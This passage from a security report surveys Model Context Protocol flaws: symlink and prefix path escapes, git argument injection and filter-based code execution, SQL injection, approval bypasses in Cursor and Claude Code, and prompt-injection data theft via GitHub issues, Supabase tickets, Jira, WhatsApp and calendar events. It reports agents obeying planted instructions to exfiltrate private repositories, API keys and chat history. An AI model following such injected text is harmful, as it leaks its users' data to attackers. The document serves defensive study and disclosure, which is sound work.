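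Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX Security's research team, suggested to bdtechtalks that the libraries block arbitrary commands unless the developer sets a flag whose name makes the danger plain. The flag would only record that the developer had accepted the risk, because the library cannot distinguish the developer's text from a stranger's. LangFlow's developers would presumably have set it, since they wanted users to enter commands. The flag might have protected Letta and DocsGPT, whose developers did not mean to offer STDIO on their websites. But both also come in versions that people run on their own machines, and the developers might have set the flag for those versions. Still, a flag would take little work to add, and reviewers could search for it in the code.

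A stricter proposal would let applications start only servers named in a fixed list. Users would pick a name instead of supplying a command. This would have prevented the settings-page attacks on hosted services, as long as strangers could not edit the list. It would be less useful on a desktop, where users need to add their own servers and an agent running under a user's account may be able to edit any list that the user can. Changes to the list would therefore need approval outside the agent's control.

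OX Security also asked for sandboxing at the protocol level, according to SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*. Of the technical proposals, only this one would also limit the damage from a malicious package. Sandboxing is difficult because servers need different permissions. A filesystem server needs access to files, for example, so somebody has to decide which folders and network addresses each server may reach. VentureBeat found no architectural change by 1 May 2026. The Model Context Protocol project lists isolating STDIO processes as a matter for its transports working group.

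## Path escapes and injection flaws in the official reference servers

A server's code has to keep the model within the limits the user set, even when the right person has chosen the command that starts the server. In 2025 researchers reported flaws in three official servers, which handle files, the version control program git and SQLite databases.

All three are reference servers, which the protocol's maintainers publish to show developers how to build their own. The README of the Model Context Protocol's server repository lists seven current servers and 13 archived ones, and warns that they are educational examples, not production software. Mistakes in them still matter because developers copy the code and many users install the examples as they are. The README itself includes ready-made entries for Claude Desktop's configuration file.

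### Deciding whether a path is inside a folder

Ana's configuration entry allows the filesystem server to open `/Users/ana/Desktop`. For every request, the server has to decide whether the path lies inside that folder. Until July 2025 it did this by comparing text. Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, a report for the security company Cymulate, quotes the check, which accepted any path that began with the same characters as the allowed folder. This gives the right answer for most paths:

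| Requested path | Begins with `/Users/ana/Desktop`? | Inside the folder? |
|---|---|---|
| `/Users/ana/Desktop/notes.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `/Users/ana/Documents/tax.pdf` | No | No |
| `/Users/ana/Desktop/../Documents/tax.pdf` | No, after simplification | No |
| `/Users/ana/Desktop-private/passwords.txt` | Yes | No |

The two dots in the third path mean "go up one folder". They are the best-known way to attempt path traversal, in which a crafted path reaches files outside the permitted folder. The server handled them correctly because it simplified the path to `/Users/ana/Documents/tax.pdf` before comparing it.

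CVE-2025-53110 let the server list, read and change files in `Desktop-private`, a separate folder next to the allowed folder `Desktop`, because its name starts with the same letters. An attacker could reach only folders with names that matched in this way, but people often keep a folder named `project-old` or `project-backup` beside `project`.

### A link that leads out of the folder

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, had no such limit. It involves symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to another path, so a program that opens one gets the file at that path. If Ana's desktop contains a link called `report.txt` that points to `/etc/sudoers`, the system file that lists who may act as administrator, the link is inside the allowed folder but the file is not.

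The server's developers had thought of this and added a check on the link's target. The check worked, but the code after it threw the result away:

1. The server compares `/Users/ana/Desktop/report.txt` with the allowed folder and accepts it.
2. It asks the operating system where the path really leads, gets `/etc/sudoers`, and raises an error because that is outside the folder.
3. An error handler catches the error. The developers wrote this handler for new files, which do not exist yet and so have no real location to look up, but it catches every error from the previous step, including the refusal.
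4. The handler checks the folder that contains the link. That folder is `Desktop`, so the server approves the original path.
5. The server opens the path, and the operating system follows the link to `/etc/sudoers`.

Writing through a link can also lead to code execution. On macOS, each user has a folder of launch agents, which are files that name programs to start at login. Beber pointed a link at a new file in that folder and had Claude write the file's contents through the server. The Mac opened the calculator at the next login. Beber lists scheduled tasks and system libraries as other possible targets.

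The attack works only if the account running the server has access to the target file and somebody has put the symbolic link on the machine. In Beber's demonstration, a second user with a weaker account on the same computer placed the link, and could also type prompts into a Claude session running with higher privileges. Few people share a computer in this way. Git repositories can contain symbolic links, so cloning a stranger's project into the allowed folder might have the same effect, but Beber did not demonstrate that.

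During the tests, Claude noticed that the folder it had just opened didn't match the server's list of allowed folders and commented that this might be a "security vulnerability", but the server had already granted access.

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fix 93 days later, on 1 July, in version 2025.7.1. Under the older numbering, the first safe version is 0.6.3 according to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), but 0.6.4 according to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025). Both flaws have an official severity score of 7.3, although the link flaw gives access to the whole disk and the other only to a few neighbouring folders. Beber scored the link flaw 8.4, according to a post reproduced by the vulnerability tracker Intruder, and that score seems fairer.

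The patch also closed a gap that neither CVE description mentions. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*, an analysis of the code changes, points out that an attacker could replace an ordinary file with a link after the server checked the path but before it wrote to it. The new version does not create a file where anything already exists. To change an existing file, it writes a temporary copy and renames that copy over the old file, which replaces a link instead of following it.

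### Three missing checks in the git server

Git records the history of a project's files. A folder that it tracks is called a repository and contains a hidden `.git` folder with the history and settings. The official git server lets a model run common git operations, and the user can name one repository for it with the `--repository` option. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, which the security company Cyata published in January 2026, describes three flaws in the server.

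In CVE-2025-68145, the server did not enforce the `--repository` option. Each tool call has its own `repo_path` argument, and the server used that path without comparing it with the configured one. The model could therefore access every repository that the user's account could open.

On its own, that flaw would have exposed only existing repositories. But the `git_init` tool, which creates a repository, accepted any folder on the machine (CVE-2025-68143). Cyata's example is `.ssh`, where many developers keep the keys they use to log in to other computers. Once `.ssh` is a repository, the other git tools can read its files into the model's context, but the attacker still needs another tool to send the keys out.

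The third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, was in the tools for comparing and switching between versions. The comparison tool ran this line:

```python
repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

The `target` should be the name of a branch or an earlier version. The server passed it to git unchanged, and git treats any argument that starts with a dash as an option. One of these options writes the result of the comparison to a file instead of returning it. An attacker who supplied that option as the `target` could overwrite any file the user could write to. The result is usually empty, so the overwritten file would usually be left empty too.

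This is argument injection, which is narrower than the command injection in mcp-remote, where the attacker's text ran as a command. He and colleagues blur the difference. In their case study of this flaw, a shell runs a second command hidden in the argument, and they class all three git flaws as critical. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) describes only file overwriting and rates the flaw 6.3, or medium.

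### Combining the git and filesystem servers

In Beber's scenario, the attacker typed prompts on the victim's computer, but in Cyata's, the attacker can use indirect prompt injection, placing instructions in a README file, bug report or web page for the model to call `git_init` on a certain folder. Cyata gives no figures on how often a model follows such instructions.

To get from there to code execution, Cyata's researchers needed a way to write files, which the filesystem server and many AI code editors provide. They first tried git hooks, scripts that git runs automatically at certain moments. This failed because hooks need execute permission, which neither the filesystem server nor the editors' own tools set.

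They then found that git filters have no such requirement. A filter is a command, named in the repository's settings, that git runs on files when it records or restores them. The attack creates a repository in a folder where the agent may write. It then uses the filesystem server to add a script, settings that define a filter to run that script, and a file for the filter to act on. When the model asks git to add that file, git runs the script with the user's permissions.

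In this attack, the filesystem server writes files only inside the allowed folder, and it cannot detect that git will treat one of them as a list of commands. A reviewer who tested the server alone would find no fault. The combination is ordinary, since the sample configuration in the official README runs the two servers side by side.

Anthropic removed `git_init`, which the attack used as its first step. But an agent that can already write to an existing repository's settings does not seem to need that step. Cyata still advises users to check which servers they run together.

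### A slow fix and a fourth flaw

Cyata reported the unchecked paths through HackerOne on 24 June 2025. The next day the report was marked "informative", a label for reports that call for no action. Cyata then looked for worse consequences and on 6 July sent a second report covering the file overwriting and code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December, almost six months after the first report. The first report should have been enough, because it already showed that a setting meant to confine the server had no effect.

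NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* lists 2025.9.25 as the version that removed `git_init`, so the fix apparently came out in September, well before the public record. The records for the other two flaws list version 2025.12.17 but describe it as not yet released. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* and Cyata both list 2025.12.18, which is the safer version to look for.

A fourth flaw became public in February 2026. *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, describes how the tool that adds files to a repository accepted paths containing ".." that led outside the repository. A later commit and push could have uploaded a private file along with the project, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026). The December fix had checked the repository's path but not the files' paths.

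The official scores, all on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale, are:

| Flaw | Server | What the server accepted | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53110 | Filesystem | A folder whose name begins like the allowed one | 7.3 | 2025.7.1 |
| CVE-2025-53109 | Filesystem | A link to a file outside the folder | 7.3 | 2025.7.1 |
| CVE-2025-68143 | Git | Any folder as a new repository | 6.5 | 2025.9.25 |
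| CVE-2025-68144 | Git | An option in place of a version name | 6.3 | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Git | A repository other than the configured one | 6.4 | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2026-27735 | Git | Files outside the repository | 6.4 | 2026.1.14 |

The git scores look low for flaws that helped researchers run code, partly because each record rates one flaw by itself. Scores also depend on the scale and the scorer. The NVD later rated the option flaw 7.1 (high) on the older version 3.1 of the scale, as Intruder shows. In September 2026, VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* reported nearly the same mistake in a separate git server and scored it 8.7.

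### How to repair such flaws

Many of the publicly reported MCP flaws are path traversal or injection flaws, which developers have known how to prevent for decades.

The server should first resolve the requested path and the allowed folder to their real locations, following every link. It should then check that the folder contains the path, comparing whole folder names so that `Desktop-private` does not count as `Desktop`. If the check fails, it should reject the request. Otherwise, it should open the resolved path, not the one it received, and guard against changes between the check and the opening. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail*, the repaired git server resolves both paths this way before it runs any operation. It needs to do so for every argument that contains a path, as the fourth flaw showed.

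When a server runs another program, it should never put data where that program expects options. The repaired git server rejects a version name that starts with a dash, then uses git to check that the name refers to something in the repository. The second check is stronger because it accepts only values known to be valid, so it doesn't depend on a complete list of bad ones.

### The archived SQLite server

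SQL injection is the database form of this mistake. A program pastes someone's text into a statement written in SQL, the language used to query most databases, and the database runs part of that text as SQL. The usual defence is a parameterised query, which sends the statement and the values separately. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that the official SQLite server did not use one.

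The company illustrates the danger with a hypothetical support desk. An attacker fills in the web form for a new ticket with text that ends the intended SQL statement and adds another. The second statement creates a ticket already marked "open", which lets the ticket skip the prompt injection screening for pending tickets. The ticket contains instructions for the support staff's AI agent, which reads them and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

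Trend Micro's suggested patch adds parameters and blocks queries with more than one statement. The parameters would help only if the caller used them, because the server's tool accepts a whole SQL query. If the model has already pasted a customer's text into that query, the server has no way to separate the customer's words from the rest. *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), from the monitoring company Datadog, observes that agents often need open-ended tools that ordinary applications would forbid.

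Trend Micro reported the flaw in the SQLite server on 11 June 2025. The maintainers had archived the server 13 days earlier. Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was "out of scope", and no patch was planned. Trend Micro objected that people had copied the code more than 5,000 times and that it now existed inside thousands of agents. The number of copies does not support the claim about agents, because GitHub counts copies of a whole repository, and this one contained all the reference servers. Nobody knows how many of those copies run the SQLite server.

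Anthropic has a reasonable case regarding the copies. It gave the code away as an example, labelled it as one, and cannot change what is in other people's repositories. The code comes with no security guarantees and will get no further fixes, according to the archive's notice, which is reproduced in Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search*. Anyone who built a product on the code is better placed to fix it and is accountable to customers.

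The case is much weaker for packages that people still install under the official name, such as the archived server for PostgreSQL, another database. The server was advertised as read-only, but a query containing several statements could end the read-only mode and then delete everything. A researcher reported this in November 2024, and Datadog reported it again in April 2025 with a patch attached. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, fixed its own copy on the day it received the patch. On 29 May, Anthropic corrected the source code and archived the server, but it did not publish the corrected version on npm. Users depended on Anthropic for a fix because only the owner of a package name can publish under it. In August, the vulnerable package still had about 21,000 downloads a week. The official README lists the PostgreSQL server as archived, but its sample configuration still installs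 that package.

An earlier Model Context Protocol security policy invited reports about the reference servers through HackerOne. A later one states that the repository is not eligible for vulnerability reporting, even though it contains the filesystem and git servers, which are still maintained. The documentation advises users to install an exact version of a reference server and update it when a security fix appears. The archived servers will not receive security fixes, so their users have to repair the code themselves or move to another server.

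## Code execution through configuration files in AI code editors

In Cyata's attack on the git server, git ran a command specified in a settings file. AI code editors have settings files that work in much the same way. Cursor, an editor built for programming with AI, lists its MCP servers in a file called `mcp.json`, in the same format as Ana's entry for Claude Desktop. Cursor runs the command in each entry, so anyone who can change the file can choose what runs on the developer's machine.

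A developer can have one such file in their home folder and another inside each project. The project's file is shared with the code, so a whole team gets the same tools without any setup. Anyone who can change the project can also add a command to the file. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, points out that developers think of these files as metadata and rarely review them as carefully as code.

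Editors therefore ask the user for approval before starting a server from a project. In 2025, researchers reported several flaws in Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code that let an attacker bypass this request or exploit an earlier approval.

### An entry that started before the user could refuse

Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, describes CVE-2025-54135 in Cursor for Aim Labs, the research team of a company that sells protection for AI systems. The attack starts with a chat message:

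1. The attacker posts a message containing instructions for an AI model in a public channel on Slack, the workplace chat service.
2. A developer has connected Cursor to Slack through an MCP server. Cursor fetches the message, perhaps because the developer asked for a summary of the channel.
3. The message persuades the model to "improve" `mcp.json` by adding a server entry.
4. Cursor shows the change as a suggestion that the developer can accept or reject, but it has already saved the change to disk.
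5. Cursor finds the new entry and runs its command immediately.

Abu's command only created an empty file. Rejecting the suggestion made no difference, because the command had already run.

The attacker needs only a place to put text that the agent will read, not access to the developer's machine or code. Abu suggests issue trackers, customer support inboxes and search results as alternatives to Slack. Abu gives no figures on how often the model followed the instruction. OX Security later found much the same weakness in Windsurf.

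The official record, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), describes a narrower flaw. Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing hidden settings file, but not before it created a new one, so the attack would work only in a project that had no `mcp.json` yet. Abu's account covers the file in the home folder and any new entry, which would expose many more people. In both accounts, the user never got to approve the command.

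The flaw has a severity score of 8.6. Aim Labs reported it on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. The patch reached users in version 1.3, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 29 July. MITRE lists 1.3.9 as the first safe version, so 1.3.9 is the better version to check for.

### An approval tied to a name

Check Point found the second Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in how the editor remembered approvals. Cursor asked about each server entry the first time it appeared. According to Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, it then stored the answer under the entry's name and did not check whether the command was still the same. Suppose a colleague adds this entry to a shared project:

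```json
"build-helper": { "command": "echo", "args": ["ready"] }
```

It prints the word "ready", and the developer approves it. A week later the colleague changes the entry:

```json
"build-helper": { "command": "calc.exe", "args": [] }
```

The next time the developer fetched the latest code or reopened the project, Cursor would open the calculator without an approval prompt. Check Point's researchers then replaced the calculator with a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's machine and accepts commands from it. Cursor restarted the shell every time the victim opened the project, so the attacker could regain access each time.

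The attacker needs write access to a project branch that the victim uses, or another way to change the file on the victim's machine. The victim has to approve the harmless entry once and then keep working as usual. The score is 7.2, lower than the Slack attack's mainly because the attacker needs this access. Write access may be easier to get than it sounds, since an outsider could propose the change to an open-source project and a maintainer might accept it.

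Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it 13 days later, also in version 1.3. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version themselves. Any change to a configuration entry, even an added space, now triggers the approval prompt again.

In August 2025 Microsoft published a fix for CVE-2025-53773, a command injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that could let an attacker run code on a developer's machine. MITRE lists the flaw with a score of 7.8.

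### Opening a project in Claude Code

Claude Code runs in a terminal, and a project can include a settings file for it, `.claude/settings.json`. When a developer starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, it prompts them to say whether they trust the files there. Donenfeld and Vanunu tested what a hostile project could do before and after the developer answered.

Check Point's researchers began with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, for example to format code after each edit. A project's settings file can define them. The researchers wrote a hook that opened the calculator at startup, started Claude Code and chose "Yes, proceed" in the dialog. The calculator opened immediately. They had expected Claude Code to ask again before running the hook, because the dialog mentioned running files "with your permission". Check Point reported this on 21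 July 2025, and Anthropic finished its fix, a clearer warning, on 26 August. The advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025), has a severity score of 8.8 but no CVE number.

The new warning also covered MCP servers, which a project lists in `.mcp.json`. The researchers then looked for a way to start a server without the user's consent. Claude Code had one setting that approved all of a project's servers in advance and another that approved servers listed by name. A project could turn on either one in its own settings file, and so approve its own commands. When the researchers tried this, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they could read it.

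This flaw is CVE-2025-59536, which has a severity score of 8.7. The attacker only has to get a developer to download a project and start Claude Code in its folder. Check Point reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it 19 days later. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), the first safe version is 1.0.111, which users with automatic updates have already received.

CVE-2026-21852 exposed the developer's API key instead of running a command. A project's settings file could change the address where Claude Code sends requests meant for Anthropic. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust dialog, each containing the key in plain text. If the file set the address to an attacker's server, the attacker would receive the key as soon as the developer started Claude Code in that project.

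An attacker could use the key to run up charges on the victim's account, and may also gain access to a team's files. Anthropic lets teams store files in shared workspaces, and every key for a workspace gives access to all the files in it. The service blocks downloads of user-uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, because files that Claude generates can be downloaded. An attacker could also delete the team's files or add new ones.

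NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026) gives a score of 5.3, based on the assumption that the attacker can do only limited damage. That seems too low for a team that keeps sensitive files in a workspace. Check Point reported the leak on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe the fix as delaying all requests until the user accepts the dialog. *TrustFall*, a report by the security company Adversa AI, describes it as a ban on setting the address in project files. The ban would protect users better, because delaying the requests doesn't protect someone who accepts the dialog.

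| Flaw | Attacker's starting position | What the user does | Score | Fixed in | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54135 (Cursor) | Can post text that the agent will read | Uses a tool that fetches the text | 8.6 | 1.3 or 1.3.9 | 22 |
| CVE-2025-54136 (Cursor) | Can change a shared project | Approves a harmless entry, later reopens the project | 7.2 | 1.3 | 13 |
| Hooks, no CVE (Claude Code) | Controls a project | Opens it and accepts the trust dialog | 8.8 | 1.0.87 | 36 |
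| CVE-2025-59536 (Claude Code) | Controls a project | Opens it | 8.7 | 1.0.111 | 19 |
| CVE-2026-21852 (Claude Code) | Controls a project | Opens it | 5.3 | 2.0.65 | 61 |

The scores for CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 are on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale and the others on version 3.1.

### What an approval should cover

A user's approval should cover only the command they approved and lapse if that command changes, and nothing from a project should run before the user approves it. Cursor broke these rules when it ran an entry that nobody had approved, and again when it applied an old approval to a new command. Claude Code accepted an approval that came from the project itself, and it used a web address set by the project before the user had answered.

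The rule is not technically difficult to follow. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, from Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, recommends that the agent compute a hash of the relevant files when the user approves them. A hash is a short code that changes if the files' contents do. The agent would compute it again at each start and, if it differs, show the user what changed and who changed it, then wait for a new approval.

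LangChain's agent software already does something similar. It stores a fingerprint of each approved server entry in the user's home folder, where project files can't alter it, and asks for approval again if the entry changes.

If an entry runs a script from the project, a colleague can change the script without changing the entry, and a fingerprint of the entry alone would miss the change. Mindgard would therefore include such scripts in the fingerprint. That still doesn't cover an entry that uses `npx` to fetch a package without a version number.

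### How far opening a project implies trust

In February 2026 Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, did not follow this rule. Once a user had trusted a folder, all three agents ran changed server commands from it without asking again. In Codex, a later change to the project's settings could also affect how strictly the agent confined commands and when it asked for approval. All three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability.

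According to Mindgard, Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace means trusting the project's future contents, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI also worried that people would stop reading the prompts if there were too many. Google said the behaviour was intended.

On balance, Mindgard has the better argument for a new prompt when server entries change, since the prompt would add little burden and Cursor already has it. Microsoft's documentation for VS Code promises a similar check. Mindgard argues that a reviewer could easily miss one changed word in a large set of changes, and that these files change so seldom that most users would hardly ever see the prompt. A server entry also runs as soon as the agent starts, possibly before the developer has looked at the new code, whereas a test runs when the developer decides to run it. The companies are right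 that a developer who trusts a project will usually run its tests and build scripts, where a malicious colleague could put the same command, and the new prompt would close only one of several routes.

Cursor treated running a command that had changed since the user approved it as a vulnerability, so the flaw has a CVE number. The makers of the other three products consider nearly the same behaviour part of the design, so it has no CVE number in those products.

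Anthropic told Adversa AI that it considers it a flaw if a project's commands run before the user accepts the trust dialog, as in CVE-2025-59536. It treats accepting the dialog as consent to the project's whole configuration, including its MCP servers. This makes the dialog's wording important, and Adversa AI found that Anthropic had weakened it. Earlier versions warned that `.mcp.json` could run code and offered to continue without the servers. In version 2.1, the dialog asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It said that Claude Code would be able to execute files "here", but did not mention MCP or that a server can read files anywhere in the user's account.

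Adversa AI tested three other command-line agents in May 2026 and found that they too started a project's servers once the user accepted the folder. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor CLI gave a general warning about MCP, and Copilot CLI did not mention MCP. All four defaulted to "yes", so pressing Enter accepted the folder. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for servers in `.mcp.json`, which some sessions skip.

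Some teams run Claude Code on a machine that automatically tests each proposed change to their code. Claude Code skips the trust dialog there, and nobody is present to answer it, so the argument that the user consented fails. In Adversa AI's demonstration, on a repository it owned, a proposed change included a server entry. The test machine started that server, which sent out the machine's stored settings, including a fake secret the researchers had planted. Teams that accept changes from strangers should not run an agent on those changes in this way, at least not on a machine that holds real passwords or keys.

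Even the narrower promise that nothing runs before the user accepts has been hard to keep. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Cursor fixed another flaw that ran a project's commands before the user had accepted. The fix took three days, and Cursor then closed the report as "informative" even though it had just fixed the flaw.

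In September the security company Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven command-line agents, including Claude Code and Codex. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) traces them to an old git feature that lets a repository's settings name a command for finding changed files. When the agents start, they use git to check the state of the project, and git runs the command. In Claude Code this happened before the user had accepted the trust dialog, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in. Cloning a repository doesn't copy these settings, so the danger is in projects that arrive as a zip file or on a shared drive. Heaton warns against using an agent to find out what is in such a folder.

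The reports on Cursor and Claude Code describe demonstrations, and Tenable states that nobody exploited either Cursor flaw before its disclosure. But attackers have started to use configuration files. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, self-spreading malware called Miasma planted the same malicious program in seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code. Such malware doesn't need a flaw in the editor if the developer has already agreed to trust the folder.

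## Demonstrated data theft through official service integrations

An agent can leak private data even when every server it uses works as designed. In 2025 security researchers showed this with the MCP servers for GitHub, Supabase (a database service) and Atlassian (which makes the Jira ticketing system). In each case an outsider wrote instructions where an agent would read them, and the agent carried them out with permissions its user had granted.

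### A GitHub issue that exposed private repositories

Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue, which is a bug report or suggestion, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that begins with such an issue. The company, which sells security tools for agents, set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. It connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's official server. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes, the server works with the user's own account, so Claude could also read the private repositories.

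1. The attacker opens an issue on the Pacman repository and puts instructions for an AI model in its text.
2. The owner asks Claude to look at the open issues.
3. Claude fetches the issues through the GitHub server and reads the instructions.
4. Claude uses the same server to read the private repositories.
5. Claude opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository and puts what it has read there. Anyone can see it.

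The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The issue was a request in ordinary English for a new chapter based on the README files of all the author's repositories. The stated reason, quoted in Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, was that the author "is not widely recognized". The model was Claude 4 Opus, then very new. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the attack at step 4 or 5. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead, but gives no figures for this or for how often the attack worked.

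### API tokens in a support ticket

Many applications keep their data in a Supabase database and use row-level security, a set of rules that control which rows each user can see. A customer can then read their own support tickets but nobody else's. A team called General Analysis showed how such a customer could access the rest of the database through a developer's agent.

According to Tansive, which makes software for running agents, the test database had one table for support tickets, one for the messages in them, and a third, `integration_tokens`, for secret API keys. The attacker posted a message in a ticket telling Cursor to read the table of keys and post its contents in the same thread.

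The attack took effect when a developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets. Willison (2025) reports in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that Cursor used the database role `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security. Cursor read the attacker's message along with the others, fetched the keys and added them to the thread, where the attacker could see them by reopening the ticket. The attack involved no SQL injection, since the agent had permission to make every query.

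### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described what such attacks have in common as a "lethal trifecta". According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send information somewhere the attacker can see. The theft fails if any of these is missing. For example, an agent that reads strangers' bug reports and posts public replies can't leak private data if it has no access to any. Even when all three are present, the model may ignore the attacker's instructions, so the trifecta identifies agents that are exposed to theft but does not predict how often an attack will work.

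The GitHub, Supabase and Atlassian servers each supply all three parts on their own. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated an attack through Atlassian's server for the network security company Cato Networks, in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*. An attacker submits a ticket through a company's public Jira support portal, and a support engineer asks an AI model to process it through the server. The model follows the instructions in the ticket with the engineer's permissions and writes internal data back into the ticket, where the attacker can read it. Waizel and colleagues also describe a longer attack in which a partner's stolen email account leads to malware on an employee's computer, but they present it only as a scenario.

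The private data and the attacker's text can also come through different servers. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test from April 2025 in which the user had connected a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one that offered a "fact of the day". After the user had approved the malicious server's tool description, the server changed it and added instructions to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history. The model did not have to call the malicious tool, because the description was already in its context. Two days later the company added a test without the malicious server, in which one incoming WhatsApp message was enough to leak the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder, and the researchers had to make the message look like part of the server's own output.

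| Demonstration | Untrusted text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Issue on a public repository | Private repositories | Public pull request |
| Supabase | Message in a support ticket | Table of API keys | Reply in the same ticket |
| Atlassian | Support ticket | Internal Jira data | The same ticket |
| WhatsApp, with a malicious server | Tool description | Chat history | Message to the attacker's number |
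| WhatsApp, without one | Incoming message | Contacts | Message to the attacker's number |

Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest part to remove, since an agent without private data or outside text is much less useful. But in all these cases the data left through an ordinary function of the service, so a firewall that let the agent contact only GitHub would not have prevented the GitHub leak.

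An agent can still leak private data when its tools restrict which web addresses it can open. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison describes a July 2026 attack on Claude's tool for opening web pages. The tool blocked addresses that the model had made up, so the model could not add private data to a link, but it allowed links that appeared on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

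### What the service providers changed

As one of several changes, GitHub (2025) announced in August 2025 that its server would check tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and other credentials, and gave prompt injection as a reason. This would help against theft of access tokens, but it wouldn't catch private information such as a salary or a plan to move abroad, because that doesn't look like a credential.

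In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter, on by default, that removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. The filter probably would not have stopped the issue in the demonstration, because its request was visible. GitHub also added an optional Lockdown mode, which withholds from the model text in public repositories written by people without permission to change the code. This mode would have blocked the attacker's issue.

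Most bug reports on a public project come from people without permission to change its code, so a maintainer who wants an agent to sort those reports has to leave Lockdown mode off. For other users, the mode may block almost everything. In Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), the tester tried to read two issues in a repository owned by GitHub. The server refused both, though the author of one probably had permission to change the code. The tester suspected that the server could not look up the author's permissions.

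Supabase first responded by having the server wrap query results in a warning telling the model not to follow instructions found in them, one of its engineers wrote on Hacker News in July 2025. The engineer said the published attacks had stopped working, even on weaker models, but called the warning a mitigation and described prompt injection as generally unsolved. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

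Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) goes further and concludes that "guardrails alone aren't enough". Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the data of a live application. The post acknowledges that many of Supabase's users build directly on their production databases, so the users most at risk are the least likely to follow this advice.

Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped Cursor from writing the keys into the ticket. It leaves the keys readable, so they could still leak through another tool in the same session. The Supabase documentation recommends this mode, but the user has to turn it on.

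The company objected to the claim that its server bypasses row-level security. It wrote that the rules remained in force, although the server "may operate at a higher privilege (as was this case)". This accurately describes the database, but it would not reassure a customer whose keys had leaked.

Atlassian responded with a note calling the use of MCP clients "a customer-elected action". The note advises customers to grant as little access as possible, require human approval for changes and keep logs, but announces no change to the server. Yet Willison's *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* quotes an earlier passage in which Atlassian advertised the server as "keeping data secure". The model in Cato Networks' attack did stay within the engineer's permissions, but the attacker was able to use those permissions through it.

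### A calendar entry that ran code

In February 2026 the browser security company LayerX reported an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who has connected Google Calendar and installed Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands on the computer. The attacker adds a calendar event called "Task Management" with instructions to download a project and run its build file. When the user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude downloads the project and runs the attacker's code.

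The researchers did not steal any data, but an attacker who can run programs on the machine can read its files and send them anywhere. An agent with a tool for running commands can therefore send data off the machine, whatever its other tools can do.

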